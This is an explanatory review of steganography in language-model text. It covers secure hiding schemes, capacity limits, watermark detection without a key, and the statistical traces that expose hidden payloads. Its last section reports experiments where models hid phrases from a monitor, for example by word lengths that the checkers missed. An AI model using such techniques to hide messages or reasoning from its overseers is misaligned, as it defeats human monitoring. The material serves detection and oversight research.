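A leaked key removes the protection completely. Suppose Eve knows that Discop's random number for a one-bit choice was 0.2. In the train example, Alice could then have written only "late" or "full", not "early". Clean text will soon contain a word that Alice couldn't have written with that key, and her own text never will, so Eve can detect the message even if Alice encrypted it separately. Reusing random numbers is also dangerous. If Alice restarts the generator with the same key and prompt for every message, "early" never appears in that position, and Eve can notice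 this without the key.

Undetectability also doesn't stop Eve from destroying the message. Hopper and colleagues define robustness separately and have to limit how much an active warden may change, because a warden who replaces every letter with a fresh sample leaves nothing for Bob to decode. In the language-model schemes, changing even one token can alter all the later distributions that Bob has to reconstruct.

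Finally, the theorem covers only the text, not the people exchanging it. Oxford Sparks' *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications*, which discusses iMEC, warns that someone could find a steganography app on the user's phone. Bob also has to store the key, run the right model on the right prompt, and act on what he reads. If Alice and Bob arrive at the same gate at midnight, the warden has good reason to suspect they communicated, even if their letters were statistically perfect.

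## How much can be hidden before a detector notices?

A longer text helps Eve detect a hidden message only if the scheme changes the model's next-token distribution. Even a slight change gives her a little more evidence with each token, so the amount Alice can safely hide depends on how much she writes.

### The square root law

Suppose that at every position the model gives "late" a probability of 3/4 and "full" 1/4. Alice uses one token in ten, at positions that only she and Bob know, and hides one full bit in each. "Late" then appears half the time at those positions, and its overall share drops from 75 to 72.5 percent. In 1,000 tokens, Eve expects 750 and finds about 725. Chance alone typically moves this count by about 14, so a shortfall of 25 is a little suspicious, but roughly one clean text in 30 would have a shortfall at least that large.

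In 100,000 tokens, the shortfall grows to 2,500 while the typical chance variation grows only to 137, so Eve can be certain. The shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the text, but chance variation grows only with its square root. To get back to her earlier risk, Alice must hide bits in only one token in a hundred, which reduces the shortfall to 250. She then hides 1,000 bits in 100,000 tokens, compared with 100 bits in 1,000 tokens, so a message ten times as long needs a hundred times as much text.

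The general argument uses KL divergence. Let q be the share of tokens that Alice uses. The divergence per token is zero when q is zero and can never be negative, so q = 0 is the lowest point of a smooth curve. Near its lowest point, such a curve looks like a parabola, and the divergence per token is about

c × q²,

where c depends on the model's distribution and the hiding method. In this example c is about 0.24. The divergence is 0.0023 bits per token at q = 0.1 and 0.000024 at q = 0.01, about a hundredth as much. Over N independent tokens the total is N × c × q². If Alice accepts a total of ε and each token she uses carries b bits, then

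q = √(ε / (cN)) and payload = b × q × N = b × √(εN / c).

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) calls this the square root law and proves a simplified version of it. The constant c is proportional to a statistical quantity called Fisher information. *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography* (Filler and Fridrich, 2009) found that, for methods that change each element of the cover independently, Fisher information describes a scheme's security as completely as the KL divergence does. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proved the law for covers in which each element depends on the one before it, which matters for text because its elements are not independent of one another.

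Experiments on images agree with the theory. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested three real hiding methods against four detectors, using many combinations of payload and image size. At a given level of detectability, the payload was nearly proportional to the square root of the image size. A capacity in bits per pixel is therefore misleading for such methods unless it comes with the image size.

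The law still applies if Alice splits her message across many short texts, provided Eve knows that they all come from Alice. The divergences of independent texts add up just as those of tokens do.

Cachin's bound converts these totals into minimum miss rates. At the Huffman code's 0.143 bits per token, 100 tokens total 14.3 bits, which leaves Alice with practically no guaranteed protection. At 0.001 bits per token, the total is only 0.1 bits, and a detector with no false alarms must miss at least 93 percent of stego texts. Even at this lower rate, Alice's protection weakens as she sends more text. After 10,000 tokens the total reaches 10 bits, and the guaranteed miss rate drops to about one in 1,000.

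### The nearest test on text

Nobody appears to have repeated the image experiment on text by measuring how the safe payload changes with length. The closest work is *L2 · M = C2 Large Language Models Are Covert Channels* (Gaure, Koffas and colleagues, 2025). Its scheme splits the model's possible tokens into two groups of nearly equal total probability, and a payload bit picks the group. The program repeats this on the chosen group until it can't find a sufficiently even split, then draws the token at random from the remaining group.

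As with ADG, an uneven split distorts the text. A split of 49 to 51 percent adds about 0.0003 bits of divergence, and a split of 45 to 55 percent adds about 0.007. Alice can require more even splits, but then she has to skip more tokens.

Gaure and colleagues assume that Eve, who runs their detector, knows the model, its settings and the prompt. At each token she computes the surprise, −log₂ of the token's probability, and compares it with the entropy of the distribution, the average surprise she should expect. In clean text the differences nearly cancel out over a long passage. Eve raises the alarm if the average difference is so large that chance would produce it in fewer than one in a million clean texts.

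With 1,000 tokens, Alice could hide about 0.9 bits per token with Llama-7B and 2.8 with GPT-2 without much risk of detection. In longer texts, Eve could detect her at lower rates. When the researchers encoded bits over their collection of about a million Llama distributions, the test results began to resemble those of clean text only below 0.5 bits per token, and a slight difference remained at 0.46. These rates may overstate how much Alice can safely hide, because Eve could accept a false alarm rate higher than one in a million, and a better test than average surprise might exist. But few real wardens would know the exact prompt and settings, which could make detection harder.

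Gaure and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that Alice should keep the imbalance of her groups below 1/√N in a text of N tokens, because telling apart two distributions that differ by δ takes on the order of 1/δ² samples. Each group should therefore hold between 49 and 51 percent of the probability for 10,000 tokens, and between 49.9 and 50.1 percent for a million.

That rule comes from the same statistics as the square root law but doesn't limit the payload in the same way. In the "late" and "full" example, Alice could reduce the distortion only by using fewer tokens. Here she can also be more selective, and a nearly even split still carries a whole bit with almost no distortion. Her safe rate should therefore fall as the text gets longer, but more slowly than the law predicts.

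### When capacity grows with length

The law doesn't apply to a perfectly secure scheme. Its payload grows in proportion to the length of the text, and each token can carry on average up to the entropy of the model's distribution. The distribution of 3/4 and 1/4 has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so 100,000 tokens can carry about 81,000 bits with no divergence, compared with the 1,000 bits Alice hid by forcing whole bits into a few tokens.

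Filler, Ker and Fridrich thought that perfect schemes for complex covers such as digital media would probably never exist, because neither Alice nor Eve knows the true distribution of photographs. Model-generated text removes this obstacle, because a language model computes its own distribution at every step. But if Eve compares Alice's text with human writing, every token gives her more evidence of the difference between the model's writing and people's. This happens however little Alice hides, so she can protect herself only by writing less text.

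Yan and Murawaki's GPT-2 tests also show how close existing schemes come to the limit. At a temperature of 1 with the full vocabulary, entropy averaged between 5.8 and 5.9 bits per token.

| Scheme | Bits per token | Share of entropy used |
|---|---|---|
| Discop, basic version | 2.31 | 39% |
| iMEC | 4.16 | 71% |
| Meteor, basic version | 4.17 | 72% |
| ADG | 4.81 | 82% |
| Discop, with a Huffman tree | 5.58 | 95% |
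| SparSamp | 5.74 | 97% |
| Arithmetic coding | 5.86 | 99.8% |
| Rotation range coding | 5.93 | 99.98% |

The weaker schemes waste entropy when several possible messages lead to the same token. Basic Discop may skip such a token, while Meteor hides only the bits that those messages have in common and loses the rest of the information when it encrypts the payload again. Pang and Bai point out that this waste is an especially serious problem with large models, which have little entropy to begin with.

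Their own scheme borrows list decoding from error correction. Bob keeps a list of about a million candidate messages rather than trying to identify the message at each token. At each step, a shared pseudorandom generator draws a token for each candidate from the model's distribution. Alice sends the token drawn for the true message, and Bob crosses out every candidate with a different token.

If "early" has a probability of 0.1 and Alice sends it, about 105,000 of 1,048,576 candidates remain, so Bob has gained about 3.3 bits. Both sides then extend each remaining candidate with a 0 and with a 1, which doubles the list. After three doublings, the list holds about 839,000 candidates, each three payload bits longer. A shared suffix at the end of the message lets Bob identify the right one among the last candidates. Pang and Bai prove that the capacity can approach the entropy limit and report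 higher capacity than seven earlier schemes on three models.

All these rates assume that Bob receives the text exactly as Alice wrote it. *Alkaid* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives up most of the capacity so that Bob can still read the message after someone has edited the text. The program generates candidate passages from the model and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into another. Passages that are too similar go into the same group and stand for the same message. If an edit changes a few words, the nearest original passage still belongs to the right group. In tests, Bob decoded 99 to 100 percent of messages correctly, but each token carried only 0.2 bits, so a 128-bit key would need 640 tokens.

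### Why confident models leave little room

GPT-2's capacity of almost six bits per token is a poor guide to newer models. The Llama-7B distributions that Gaure and colleagues collected averaged only about 1.15 bits of entropy, even though the prompt asked for a humorous story in the style of Shakespeare and the temperature was 1.1. Part of the difference comes from their top-p setting of 0.95, which removed the least likely tokens. At 1.15 bits per token, a perfect scheme needs about 111 tokens to hide a 128-bit key, compared with 22 at GPT-2's rate.

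The limit is tightest where one continuation is clearly right. After "Escherichia", where the model gives "coli" a probability of 99.5 percent, the entropy is about 0.05 bits, so Alice would need around nineteen such positions to hide one bit without distortion. Zamir (2024) notes in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* that if a model always gives the same answer to a prompt, no payload can go undetected.

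Alice may then want to exceed the entropy limit and accept some distortion, which OD-Stega allows. Huang and colleagues solve this trade-off exactly for both total variation distance and KL divergence.

The square root law applies here too, but only to the extra payload. A slight flattening of the distribution raises its entropy in proportion to the change, while the divergence grows with the square of the change. If Alice uses the distribution of 3/4 and 1/4 again and accepts a total divergence of one bit, she can hide about 7 bits in 100 tokens beyond the 81 that a perfect scheme allows, a gain of 9 percent. In 10,000 tokens she gains about 80 bits on top of 8,113, or 1 percent. Deliberate distortion therefore gives the largest percentage gain in short texts. Huang and colleagues achieved gains of up to 20 percent at low risk, mostly in texts of 25 tokens.

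### Watermarks in deployed models

Text watermarks apply the same principles to nearly the shortest possible message, usually only that a certain model helped produce the text. They can spread this message over hundreds of tokens.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company began marking the text of new Claude models to comply with the EU's AI Act. When several words would work equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", the model chooses between them using a secret key and the few preceding words instead of the usual random number. Anthropic says the mark has no practical effect on quality, is invisible to readers, and contains no information about the user, their organisation or the chat. Someone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing the text.

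The mark depends on entropy, which limits where it can be detected. Anthropic says that detection works poorly on short samples and that factual passages carry less of the mark. For example, only "Mathematica" is correct after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the key cannot affect the choice of word. Code usually carries less of the mark than prose, and a text that Claude has only proofread may contain too few of Claude's words to test.

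Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 4.5 by November 2026. The detector was in private preview for organisations such as regulators, media and independent researchers, so everyone else had to look for the watermark without the key.

### Finding a watermark without the key

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the method as a knockout tournament. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and uses a key and the preceding words to label each one 0 or 1. A candidate labelled 1 beats one labelled 0, and ties are broken at random. Later rounds use other keys.

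In a single round with two candidates, "late" might have a probability of 1/2, and "full" and "early" 1/4 each. If the key labels "late" 1 and the others 0 in this context, "late" wins whenever the program draws it at least once, which happens 75 percent of the time. In another context the labels may favour "full", and averaged over all possible labels, each word keeps its original probability. This bias is hard to see in an ordinary text because most contexts occur only once. Someone who can make the model write the same context hundreds of times may find that it consistently favours certain words.

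Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, built tests for three families of watermark that need nothing but repeated queries:

- Red-green watermarks raise the scores of certain tokens, and the preceding words determine which ones. The test asks the model to complete a sentence made of a phrase such as "I bought" and a repeated digit by choosing one of four fruits. It uses ten phrases and nine digits, with 100 answers for each combination. If a digit shifts the choice of fruit in the same direction after many different phrases, the model is probably marked.
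- Fixed-sampling watermarks take their random numbers from a secret list of limited length and start at a random place in it. The same prompt and starting place always produce the same text. With a list of 256 entries, 1,000 queries should produce only about 251 different answers, while an unmarked model should produce 1,000.
- Cache-augmented watermarks switch off when the same context comes up again, in order to protect the distribution. The test compares the model's choices in a fresh context with its choices in a repeated one, using 75 queries for each.

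The three tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 respectively. On open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves, each test detected only the family of watermarks it was designed for. The fixed-sampling result shows why it isn't enough to prove that each answer follows the model's distribution. A large collection of answers can still contain repeats that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro, but none of those models was known to have one, so the result is little evidence of how the tests perform on a commercial product.

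Desyatirikov ran ten versions of the red-green test, which can also detect SynthID-Text, on Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic says is watermarked. None of them detected a watermark. This may be because SynthID-Text leaves repeated contexts unmarked. If Anthropic's program also counts contexts in the user's prompt, a digit string that the model copies from the prompt is already a repeat. Desyatirikov made an open model's watermark count prompt contexts too, and this change alone stopped the test from working, although the watermark was still active.

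In a redesigned test, the model receives a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and has to write it without them, which makes it produce a new context. The test uses nine numbers that differ only in their last digit. On Fable, the average share of one favoured fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on that digit, compared with 7 points on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Claude Sonnet 5, which were not yet marked. But Fable refused 44 percent of the requests, and it refused some digits more often than others. Under the rules Desyatirikov fixed in advance, the result was inconclusive. An unmarked open model showed a range of 59 points in the same test, so a large range alone is weak evidence of a mark.

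The best evidence came in November, after Anthropic had listed Sonnet 5 as marked. On the same prompts, with no refusals, the model's range rose from 12 to 47 points, and the digits shifted its choices in much the same pattern as Fable's, as we would expect if the two models share a watermark key. Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had also listed by then, still showed almost no effect, and Desyatirikov could not explain why. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that evidence about a family of watermarks isn't evidence about a particular deployment, whose settings the vendor keeps secret.

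### Undetectable watermarks

In 2023, Christ, Gunn and Zamir proved that a watermark can also be designed so that no efficient test can distinguish the marked model from the original without the key, even if the tester chooses many prompts and adapts them to earlier answers. As Zamir explains, the program starts every answer with true random numbers and adds up how surprising each token is. Once the total reaches a set threshold, it feeds the text so far into a keyed function, which supplies the random numbers for the rest. Because that opening will practically never occur twice, the program never reuses a random number, and the tester can't recreate the same conditions.

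The scheme's drawback is that it leaves an answer unmarked if the answer has too little entropy. If the threshold were 128 bits of entropy, a model with 1.15 bits per token would write about 111 tokens before the mark began. Gloaguen and colleagues considered the scheme not yet practical.

Zamir's extension adds a payload. Each payload bit becomes another input to the keyed function, and Bob scores how well the tokens fit a 0 and a 1. When one score is high enough, he moves on to the next bit. He needs the key but not the prompt or the model, unlike in most of the schemes above. The payload still grows in proportion to the length of the text, but at a much lower rate. In Zamir's example, an email of about 150 words from Llama 2 hides ten bits, enough for the initials "OZ".

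The email in that example was supposed to be anonymous, but it contained the initials of the person who had asked for it. A provider could use such a scheme to put a user's identity into every answer, and no efficient test of the text would reveal it without the key. Querying the model is therefore not enough for outsiders to confirm Anthropic's statement that its watermark carries no identifying information.

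## Where do schemes with security proofs leave traces in practice?

A security proof assumes that probabilities are exact and that Bob recovers every token Alice chose. Real programs round their numbers and send text instead of tokens, and the same model can compute slightly different probabilities on different machines. Some of these departures from the proof give Eve evidence. Others mostly stop Bob from reading the message, and Eve benefits only from what Alice does to fix them.

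### Very unlikely tokens

Arithmetic coding and Meteor both pick each token by where a number falls on a line. In theory the line is continuous, but a program that uses 12-bit numbers can represent only 4,096 points on it. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should get 0.41 of a point. If the program rounds that down to zero, the token can never appear, and if it rounds up to one, the token appears about 2.4 times as often as it should.

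With 32 bits there are 4.3 billion points, so only far less likely tokens run into this problem. But a model's vocabulary often has more than 100,000 tokens, most of which make no sense at any given position, and their tiny probabilities add up. In *STEALTH*, Fleshman (2026) calculates that 32-bit arithmetic coding on Qwen2.5 can't reach tokens with a combined probability of 1.7 in a million at each step.

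Cao, Wang and Hu built a detector on this gap in their 2026 paper *Breaking the "Provable Security"* and used it to detect text from arithmetic coding and Meteor. Eve runs the model over the suspect text, looks up the probability of each token and counts those below a threshold, such as 1 in 17 million. The model's probabilities also tell her how many such tokens to expect. If she expects E and finds O, her score is roughly

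z = (E − O) / √E.

The score is positive when a text has too few unlikely tokens and negative when it has too many. Clean text rarely scores above 2 or below −2.

Such tokens are rare, so the test needs a lot of text. Fleshman repeated it on comments that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote about news articles. About 880,000 tokens of clean text should contain 74 tokens with a probability below 1 in 17 million, or one in every 12,000. Eve would have to read about 36,000 tokens without finding one before the absence became significant at the 5 percent level. By the same calculation, she would need about 1.8 million tokens, or some 12,000 comments, to detect the smaller gap that 32-bit arithmetic coding leaves on Qwen2.5.

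These are the scores at three thresholds:

| Source of the text | Below 1 in 66,000 | Below 1 in 17 million | Below 1 in 4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic coding, 12-bit | −8.3 | −56.4 | −385.2 |
| Arithmetic coding, 16-bit | −1.0 | −1.7 | −18.5 |
| Arithmetic coding, 32-bit | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.4 |
| STEALTH | 0.3 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Ordinary sampling, Hugging Face default | 3.7 | 6.4 | 1.3 |

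Coarse versions of arithmetic coding are easy to detect, while the result at 32 bits is borderline. Here unlikely tokens appear too often instead of vanishing, probably because the program rounds small probabilities up. Since the direction of the error depends on the implementation, Eve should check for both too many and too few unlikely tokens.

Higher precision removes the trace for practical purposes. In *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, Jiang (2026) used 64-bit floating-point numbers and calculated that ordinary sampling would produce one of the unreachable tokens less than once in 8 billion tokens. The trace therefore comes from the precision of a particular program, not from arithmetic coding itself. Fleshman's own scheme, STEALTH, doesn't use a line. It draws a keyed random number for each token, divides it by the token's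 probability and outputs the token with the smallest result. The tokens it can't reach have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁷.

The text in the last row of the table contains no hidden message, yet it scores 6.4 because only about 19 of the expected 74 tokens appeared. This shortage comes from Hugging Face's default sampler, which adds up the probabilities in 32-bit floating point. When the total is close to 1, adding a very small probability no longer changes it. If Eve treats every shortage as a sign of a payload, she will accuse people who are just using common software.

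The same flaw could also expose a scheme that has no rounding fault. STEALTH's score of 1.6 corresponds to about 60 tokens, three times as many as in the clean text from the default sampler. This doesn't contradict Fleshman's proof, which compares STEALTH with exact sampling from the model's probabilities. But if Eve has hundreds of thousands of tokens from Alice and knows that everyone else uses the default sampler, the surplus is evidence against Alice.

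Eve needs the model, the prompt and the sampling settings for this test, because many ordinary words look very improbable under the wrong prompt. Detectors that see only the words do much worse. On single comments, a fine-tuned RoBERTa separated 12-bit arithmetic coding from clean text with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.59, while a detector that also used the model's probabilities reached 0.67. Against STEALTH, the second detector's AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.52. This is stronger evidence than the similar scores in Yan and Murawaki's test, because Fleshman also showed that the detector can find a flawed scheme.

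### Truncated vocabularies

Many programs exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling, like top-p, does this, keeping only the k most likely tokens at each step. Jiang counts a scheme as exact if it matches ordinary sampling with the same k, so the guarantee fails if Alice's program uses top-k sampling and the clean program doesn't.

If the truncation removes 2 percent of the probability at each step, clean text contains an excluded token about once in 50 tokens, and only 1.8 percent of clean 200-token texts contain none. Alice's program can't produce an excluded token, so Eve can clear any text that contains one with certainty. The absence of excluded tokens is only statistical evidence against a text, and it gets stronger as the text gets longer.

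In Jiang's English tests, a program limited to 16 candidate tokens could use 64 percent of the entropy in the model's full distribution, compared with 98.5 percent when it had the whole vocabulary of 128,000. To exploit a difference between the hiding program's limit and the clean program's, Eve has to know the model, the prompt and the clean program's settings. The fault is in the settings and disappears when both programs use the same ones. Truncation can also hide other faults. If the clean program uses top-k or top-p, its text has few or no extremely unlikely tokens, so Cao, Wang and Hu's test has little or nothing to count.

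### When the text splits into different tokens

The proofs usually assume that Bob receives Alice's tokens, but as the "mountain" example showed, he may split the text into different tokens and decode the wrong bits. In Jiang's example, the program picks "week" and then "end", but Bob's software reads "weekend" as one token. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024), which introduced a repair called SyncPool, therefore treats converting tokens to text and back as a necessary part of any scheme.

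At most 8 in 1,000 tokens in Jiang's English, Chinese and Japanese texts differed from the usual split, but one such token can be enough to lose the message. Without a repair, decoding failed for 23 of 600 English texts, 67 of 600 Chinese and 72 of 600 Japanese, most of them 128 tokens long. These failures don't help Eve, because ordinary sampling produces the same unusual splits and "weekend" looks the same however it is split, but some of the repairs do help her.

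The simplest repairs remove candidates until the text can be split in only one way. Suppose the model gives "morning" a probability of 0.6, "week" 0.3 and "weekend" 0.1. A filter called Basic drops every candidate that forms the beginning of another, so "week" disappears and the others grow to fill the gap. Another filter, MWIS, keeps the set with the most probability and drops "weekend" instead. If a filter removes a share r of the probability and scales up the rest in proportion, the KL divergence of stego from cover is

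−log₂(1 − r),

which is 0.51 bits for Basic and 0.15 for MWIS in this example. (In Cachin's direction, from cover to stego, the divergence is infinite, because clean text can contain a word that the filter never allows.) A gentler filter, stepwise verification, keeps both words and rejects a token only if adding it would make the text split differently, such as "end" after "week".

Jiang measured the divergence of each method from ordinary sampling. Converted to bits per token, the results with 4,096 candidates were:

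| Repair | English | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.47 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| MWIS | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.123 |
| Stepwise verification | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| SyncPool | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Basic distorts the text so much that Eve may not need the model. The filter drops "the" whenever "then" or "they" is also a candidate, because both begin with "the", and a simple count of common short words would probably reveal the shortage. MWIS diverges about as much as Huffman coding did in Dai and Cai's tests, so Eve would do better if she had the model, the prompt and the settings. The figures for stepwise verification may overstate what she can see, because some of the difference is in how the program split the text, not in the words themselves.

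Jiang also used a chi-square test to compare each scheme's next-token frequencies after fixed passages with the model's. Basic and MWIS failed after at least 13 of 20 passages in every setting. SyncPool, Jiang's own method and the unrepaired scheme together failed 28 of 540 tests, about as many as expected by chance. But a warden seldom sees many continuations of the same passage and would have to combine evidence from different positions.

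The filters themselves cause these distortions, so better arithmetic won't remove them. SyncPool avoids them by grouping "week" and "weekend" into a pool with a probability of 0.4. The payload determines whether the pool or "morning" is selected, and if it is the pool, shared random numbers give "week" three times out of four. Every word keeps its probability, but the choice inside the pool carries no payload. With the full English vocabulary, SyncPool could use only 13 percent of the entropy. In Jiang's method, the shared key determines only whether a token stops at "week" or goes on, and the method used 91 percent.

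A sender can also discard a text that Bob would misread and generate another. Jiang puts the resulting divergence at up to 0.19 bits per text, so Eve would need many texts to notice it. The evidence is clearest to someone with a record of the tokens, such as the model's operator. About 12 in 100 ordinary Japanese texts of this length should contain an unusual token split that breaks decoding, but a sender who always retries would produce none.

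Whether a repair changes the distribution can depend on how the clean text used for comparison is generated. Yan and colleagues' survey lists ReTokSync, which resets the encoder whenever the text splits into tokens differently, among the methods that leave the distribution unchanged. Jiang points out that this is true only if the program generating the clean text also splits its text again before every step, which ordinary samplers don't do.

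### Reused random numbers

Fleshman notes that arithmetic coding reuses randomness from one token to the next. In the earlier example, the number 0.84375 selected "full" and then helped select "again". With exact arithmetic and a fresh encrypted payload, a number that selects "full" is equally likely to lie anywhere in the stretch for "full", so the reuse alone doesn't change the word frequencies. But the reuse rules out a proof that relies on fresh random numbers for every token.

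Eve gains more when a program repeats its random numbers in different texts, as in the Discop example. STEALTH's proof rules this out by requiring a new nonce (a number mixed with the key) for every message. If faulty software reused the nonce, the random numbers for the first token could vary only with the first four bits of the payload, so Alice's answers to a given prompt could start with at most 16 different tokens. Eve could detect this from a collection of such answers, without the model.

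### Where the text stops

A clean text normally ends when the model generates an end-of-text token. According to Fleshman, arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop stop when they run out of payload, and iMEC stops when the payload is nearly certain to decode correctly. Their texts may therefore break off mid-sentence, which Eve can notice without access to the model. But she needs to know how clean texts end, because an operator may also cut those off at a fixed length. As with rotation range coding, the trace comes from the stopping rule, not the choice of tokens.

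STEALTH lets the model finish each comment, but a message needs a second comment if the first can't carry the whole payload, as happened with 37 of 600 messages. Because the key can affect how many comments a message takes, a sender who stops as soon as the payload fits gives Eve a small clue. Fleshman bounds her extra advantage at about 6 percentage points.

### Different hardware

Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of its terms. Different types of graphics processor add terms in different orders, and the order can also change on a single processor when it reads a finished text in one pass instead of generating it token by token. Fleshman compared two Nvidia processors, the H100 and the A6000, running the same models on the same texts. The total variation distance between their next-token distributions averaged 0.8 to 1.4 percent, and the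 distributions did not match exactly at any position.

Mismatched hardware is mainly a problem for Bob. With arithmetic coding and Discop, he could read every message on the sender's type of processor and none on the other. Both methods require his computations to match the sender's exactly, and using different processors breaks that match. STEALTH adds enough redundancy to tolerate the differences. With enough text, it decoded every message in Fleshman's tests, even when Bob used a model from another family. An overseer therefore can't rely on mismatched hardware to prevent hidden communication.

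Schemes that need exact agreement between sender and receiver can run both sides in 64-bit arithmetic. This worked on the hardware Fleshman tested, but only after he changed several software operations that silently fell back to 32 bits. It also creates a new trace, because most operators run their models in 16-bit formats. A warden with a 16-bit and a 64-bit copy of the model can check which one gives a comment's tokens the higher probability, and the evidence adds up over many comments. She also needs the prompts and must know that 64-bit text is unusual in the channel. Her test detects the sender's number format, so an honest user of 64-bit arithmetic would look just as suspicious.

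Hardware differences also limit Eve's tests. If two distributions have a total variation distance of d, the KL divergence between them is at least 2d²/ln 2 bits. The lowest average distance between the two processors was 0.84 percent, which gives a KL divergence of at least 0.0002 bits per token. That is slightly more than the 0.00016 bits that Yan and Murawaki measured for ADG on GPT-2. If Eve doesn't know which hardware produced the clean text, she could easily mistake a different processor for a payload that small.

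## Can a monitor spot messages that models hide when asked to?

A chatbot asked to hide a message has no outside program to steer its sampling. It gets the message and a code in its prompt and has to find sentences that fit the code and still answer the user's question. The security proofs don't cover this case, because the message and the extra instruction can change the next-token distribution throughout the answer. An agent with tools may do better, because it can run code for a stronger scheme than it could carry out by choosing words alone.

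The train sentence shows how hiding a message can change the text. Suppose a word with an even number of letters stands for 0 and a word with an odd number stands for 1. "Late" and "full" have four letters and "early" has five, so random payload bits make "early" appear half the time instead of a quarter. "Coli" has four letters, so if the next bit after "Escherichia" is 1, the model has to write the wrong word or plan a different sentence. A reader may notice such changes, and most experiments have tested whether another language model does.

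### The 2025 baseline

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian et al., 2025) tested whether models could pass each other short encoded messages and whether they could reason in encoded text. In the message test, one instance of a model hid a phrase in its answer to an ordinary request, and another instance tried to recover it, while a monitor looked for anything suspicious.

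Under standard conditions, the models could not encode even short messages without the monitor noticing. They could succeed with extra help, such as an unmonitored scratchpad and a chance to agree on a code beforehand. A scratchpad lets a model fix words that break the code before it writes its answer, and agreeing on the code means the receiver doesn't have to guess it.

In the reasoning test, the models had to track a changing state, such as a position in a maze. They showed some ability to do this in simple codes, including hexadecimal, but could rarely hide the reasoning inside an unrelated answer well enough to fool the monitor. Zolkowski and colleagues concluded that these abilities were probably not enough to get past a well-designed monitor at the time.

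### 7,200 answers with a hidden phrase

Tailor, Pan and colleagues gave their models both kinds of help in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, published in October 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 400 answers for each of six codes, 7,200 in total. Each answer had to respond to an everyday request and hide a phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters. The sender and receiver both had the code, while the monitor had access to only the request and the final answer.

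Three of the codes write the phrase in binary, hexadecimal or Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 printable characters. Another swaps each letter for a different one according to a fixed table. The other two spell out the phrase with the first letters of either every sentence or every other sentence.

Each model then tried to decode its own answers in a fresh session. Gemini recovered 2,140 of its 2,400 phrases, Claude 1,411 and GPT 1,270. Tailor and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that was given each phrase and checked whether the text contained it. At first the program searched only for the obvious forms of each code, such as a literal string of zeros and ones. It found no phrases in Gemini's 400 binary answers, although Gemini had decoded 331 of them correctly.

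The binary code fixes the bits for each letter but not how those bits should appear in the answer. A row of zeros and ones would be conspicuous, and many of Gemini's answers turned out to carry the bits in other ways. One of them hid the phrase "serene lakes" and began like this:

| Word | That | old | union | was | soon | made | the | first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
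| Bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the standard computer code for text, 01110011 is the letter "s". The next eight words, "league set out then with its huge reach", give 01100101, which is "e". At one bit per word, the whole phrase, including the space, takes 96 words.

After studying examples like this, the researchers added six patterns based on word lengths or initial letters to their program. It then found the phrase in 706 more texts, 675 of them by Gemini. Nobody had told the models to use these patterns. The matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the same search found none in 1,500 texts when the researchers replaced the real phrase with an unrelated one. But a match doesn't prove that the model deliberately chose that pattern.

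### Why failing to decode a message proves little

The added patterns raised the share of Gemini's texts with a confirmed phrase from 43 to 71 percent, although the texts had not changed. This moved Gemini from last place to first among the three models. The list of patterns is probably still incomplete, because the models correctly decoded another 946 phrases that the program could not find.

Some of those 946 texts may use patterns that nobody has thought of, and others may contain faulty encodings that the receiving model repaired. The models recovered 294 phrases with the two codes based on sentence initials even though the required letters were not all in place.

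This repair can also undo deliberate edits. The researchers changed one letter of the hidden phrase in 58 of Gemini's texts and asked Gemini to decode them. It returned the original phrase 44 times and the edited one only four times. In one case, they changed "ocean trash" to "pcean trash", and Gemini returned "pecan trash". When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. So an overseer who asks a language model to decode a suspect text may get an answer that is partly a guess at a sensible phrase.

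Models also overlook messages. The program found the phrase in 168 texts that the original model had failed to decode. Given the same 158 texts with the odd-even pattern, Gemini recovered the phrase from 157, GPT from 19 and Claude from one. In a smaller test, GPT and Claude received the exact extraction rule and the location of the coded words but didn't extract the right bits from any of 12 such texts. When the researchers supplied the bits, GPT decoded all 12 phrases and Claude 11. The two models failed mostly at counting letters, which a conventional program does without error once someone thinks to have it count them.

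Eve also has a harder task than the researchers' program, which knew what phrase to look for. She has to try many patterns and recognise a message when she finds one. If Alice encrypted the phrase first, even the right pattern would give Eve only random-looking bits. An unsuccessful search therefore rules out only readable messages in the patterns she tried.

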